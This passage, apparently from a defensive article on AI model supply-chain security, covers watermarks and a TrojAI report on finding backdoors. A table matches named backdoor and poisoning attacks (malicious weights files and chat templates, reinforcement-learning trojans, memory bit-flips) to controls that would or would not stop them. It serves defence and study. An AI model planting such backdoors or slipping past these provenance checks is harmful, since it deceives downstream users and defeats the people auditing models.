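A mark helps the owner more than the downstream user. It shows that one model descends from another, but not whether someone has tampered with the copy. An attacker who flipped 68 bits in a marked model, for example, would probably leave the mark in place. The user also can't check for the mark without the owner's replacement parts.

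### Which control would have stopped which attack

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that tested methods for finding backdoors in finished models. It recommends combining provenance checks with careful data selection, input filtering, ordinary cybersecurity and monitoring of the model in use. It also advises organisations to have a dedicated team test models before critical use. The report warns that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

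The table compares four controls against the attacks described so far. "Safe format" means loading only safetensors weights, with no custom code. "Signature" means accepting a file only if the user's intended publisher has signed all of it. "Build record" means a signed list of the inputs and process used to build the model. "Repeated training" means an outsider repeats the whole run from the stated inputs and gets an exact match, which is rarely practical today. A dash means the control doesn't apply.

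| Attack | Safe format | Signature | Build record | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | Only if the user also refuses to run the script | Yes, if OpenAI signed the original | – | – |
| Mir2k's hidden program | Yes | No, the attacker is the publisher | No | – |
| timdedid's chat template | No | No, the attacker is the publisher | No | – |
| TrojDRL, SleeperNets, Q-Incept, BadRL or PNAct, by a dishonest trainer | No | No | No, the trainer can lie | Yes |
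| TrojDRL, SleeperNets or Q-Incept, by an intruder | No | No, the firm signs the poisoned policy | Unlikely | Yes, on a clean machine |
| InfrectroRL or Lazarus, in a doctored copy | No | Yes | Yes, if it includes the original's hash | Yes |
| TrojanentRL | No | Only if the library is a doctored copy | Identifies the library | No, if the library is the same |
| Daze | No | Only if the simulator is a doctored copy | Identifies the simulator | No, if the simulator is the same |
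| SCAB opponent or backdoored teacher | No | Only if the model is a doctored copy | Identifies the opponent or teacher | No, if the opponent or teacher is the same |
| BadVLA, INFUSE or Kerkoporta, by the publisher | No | No | No, the publisher can lie | Yes, if the publisher hid the poisoned data |
| FlipVLA, in a running computer's memory | No | No | No | No |
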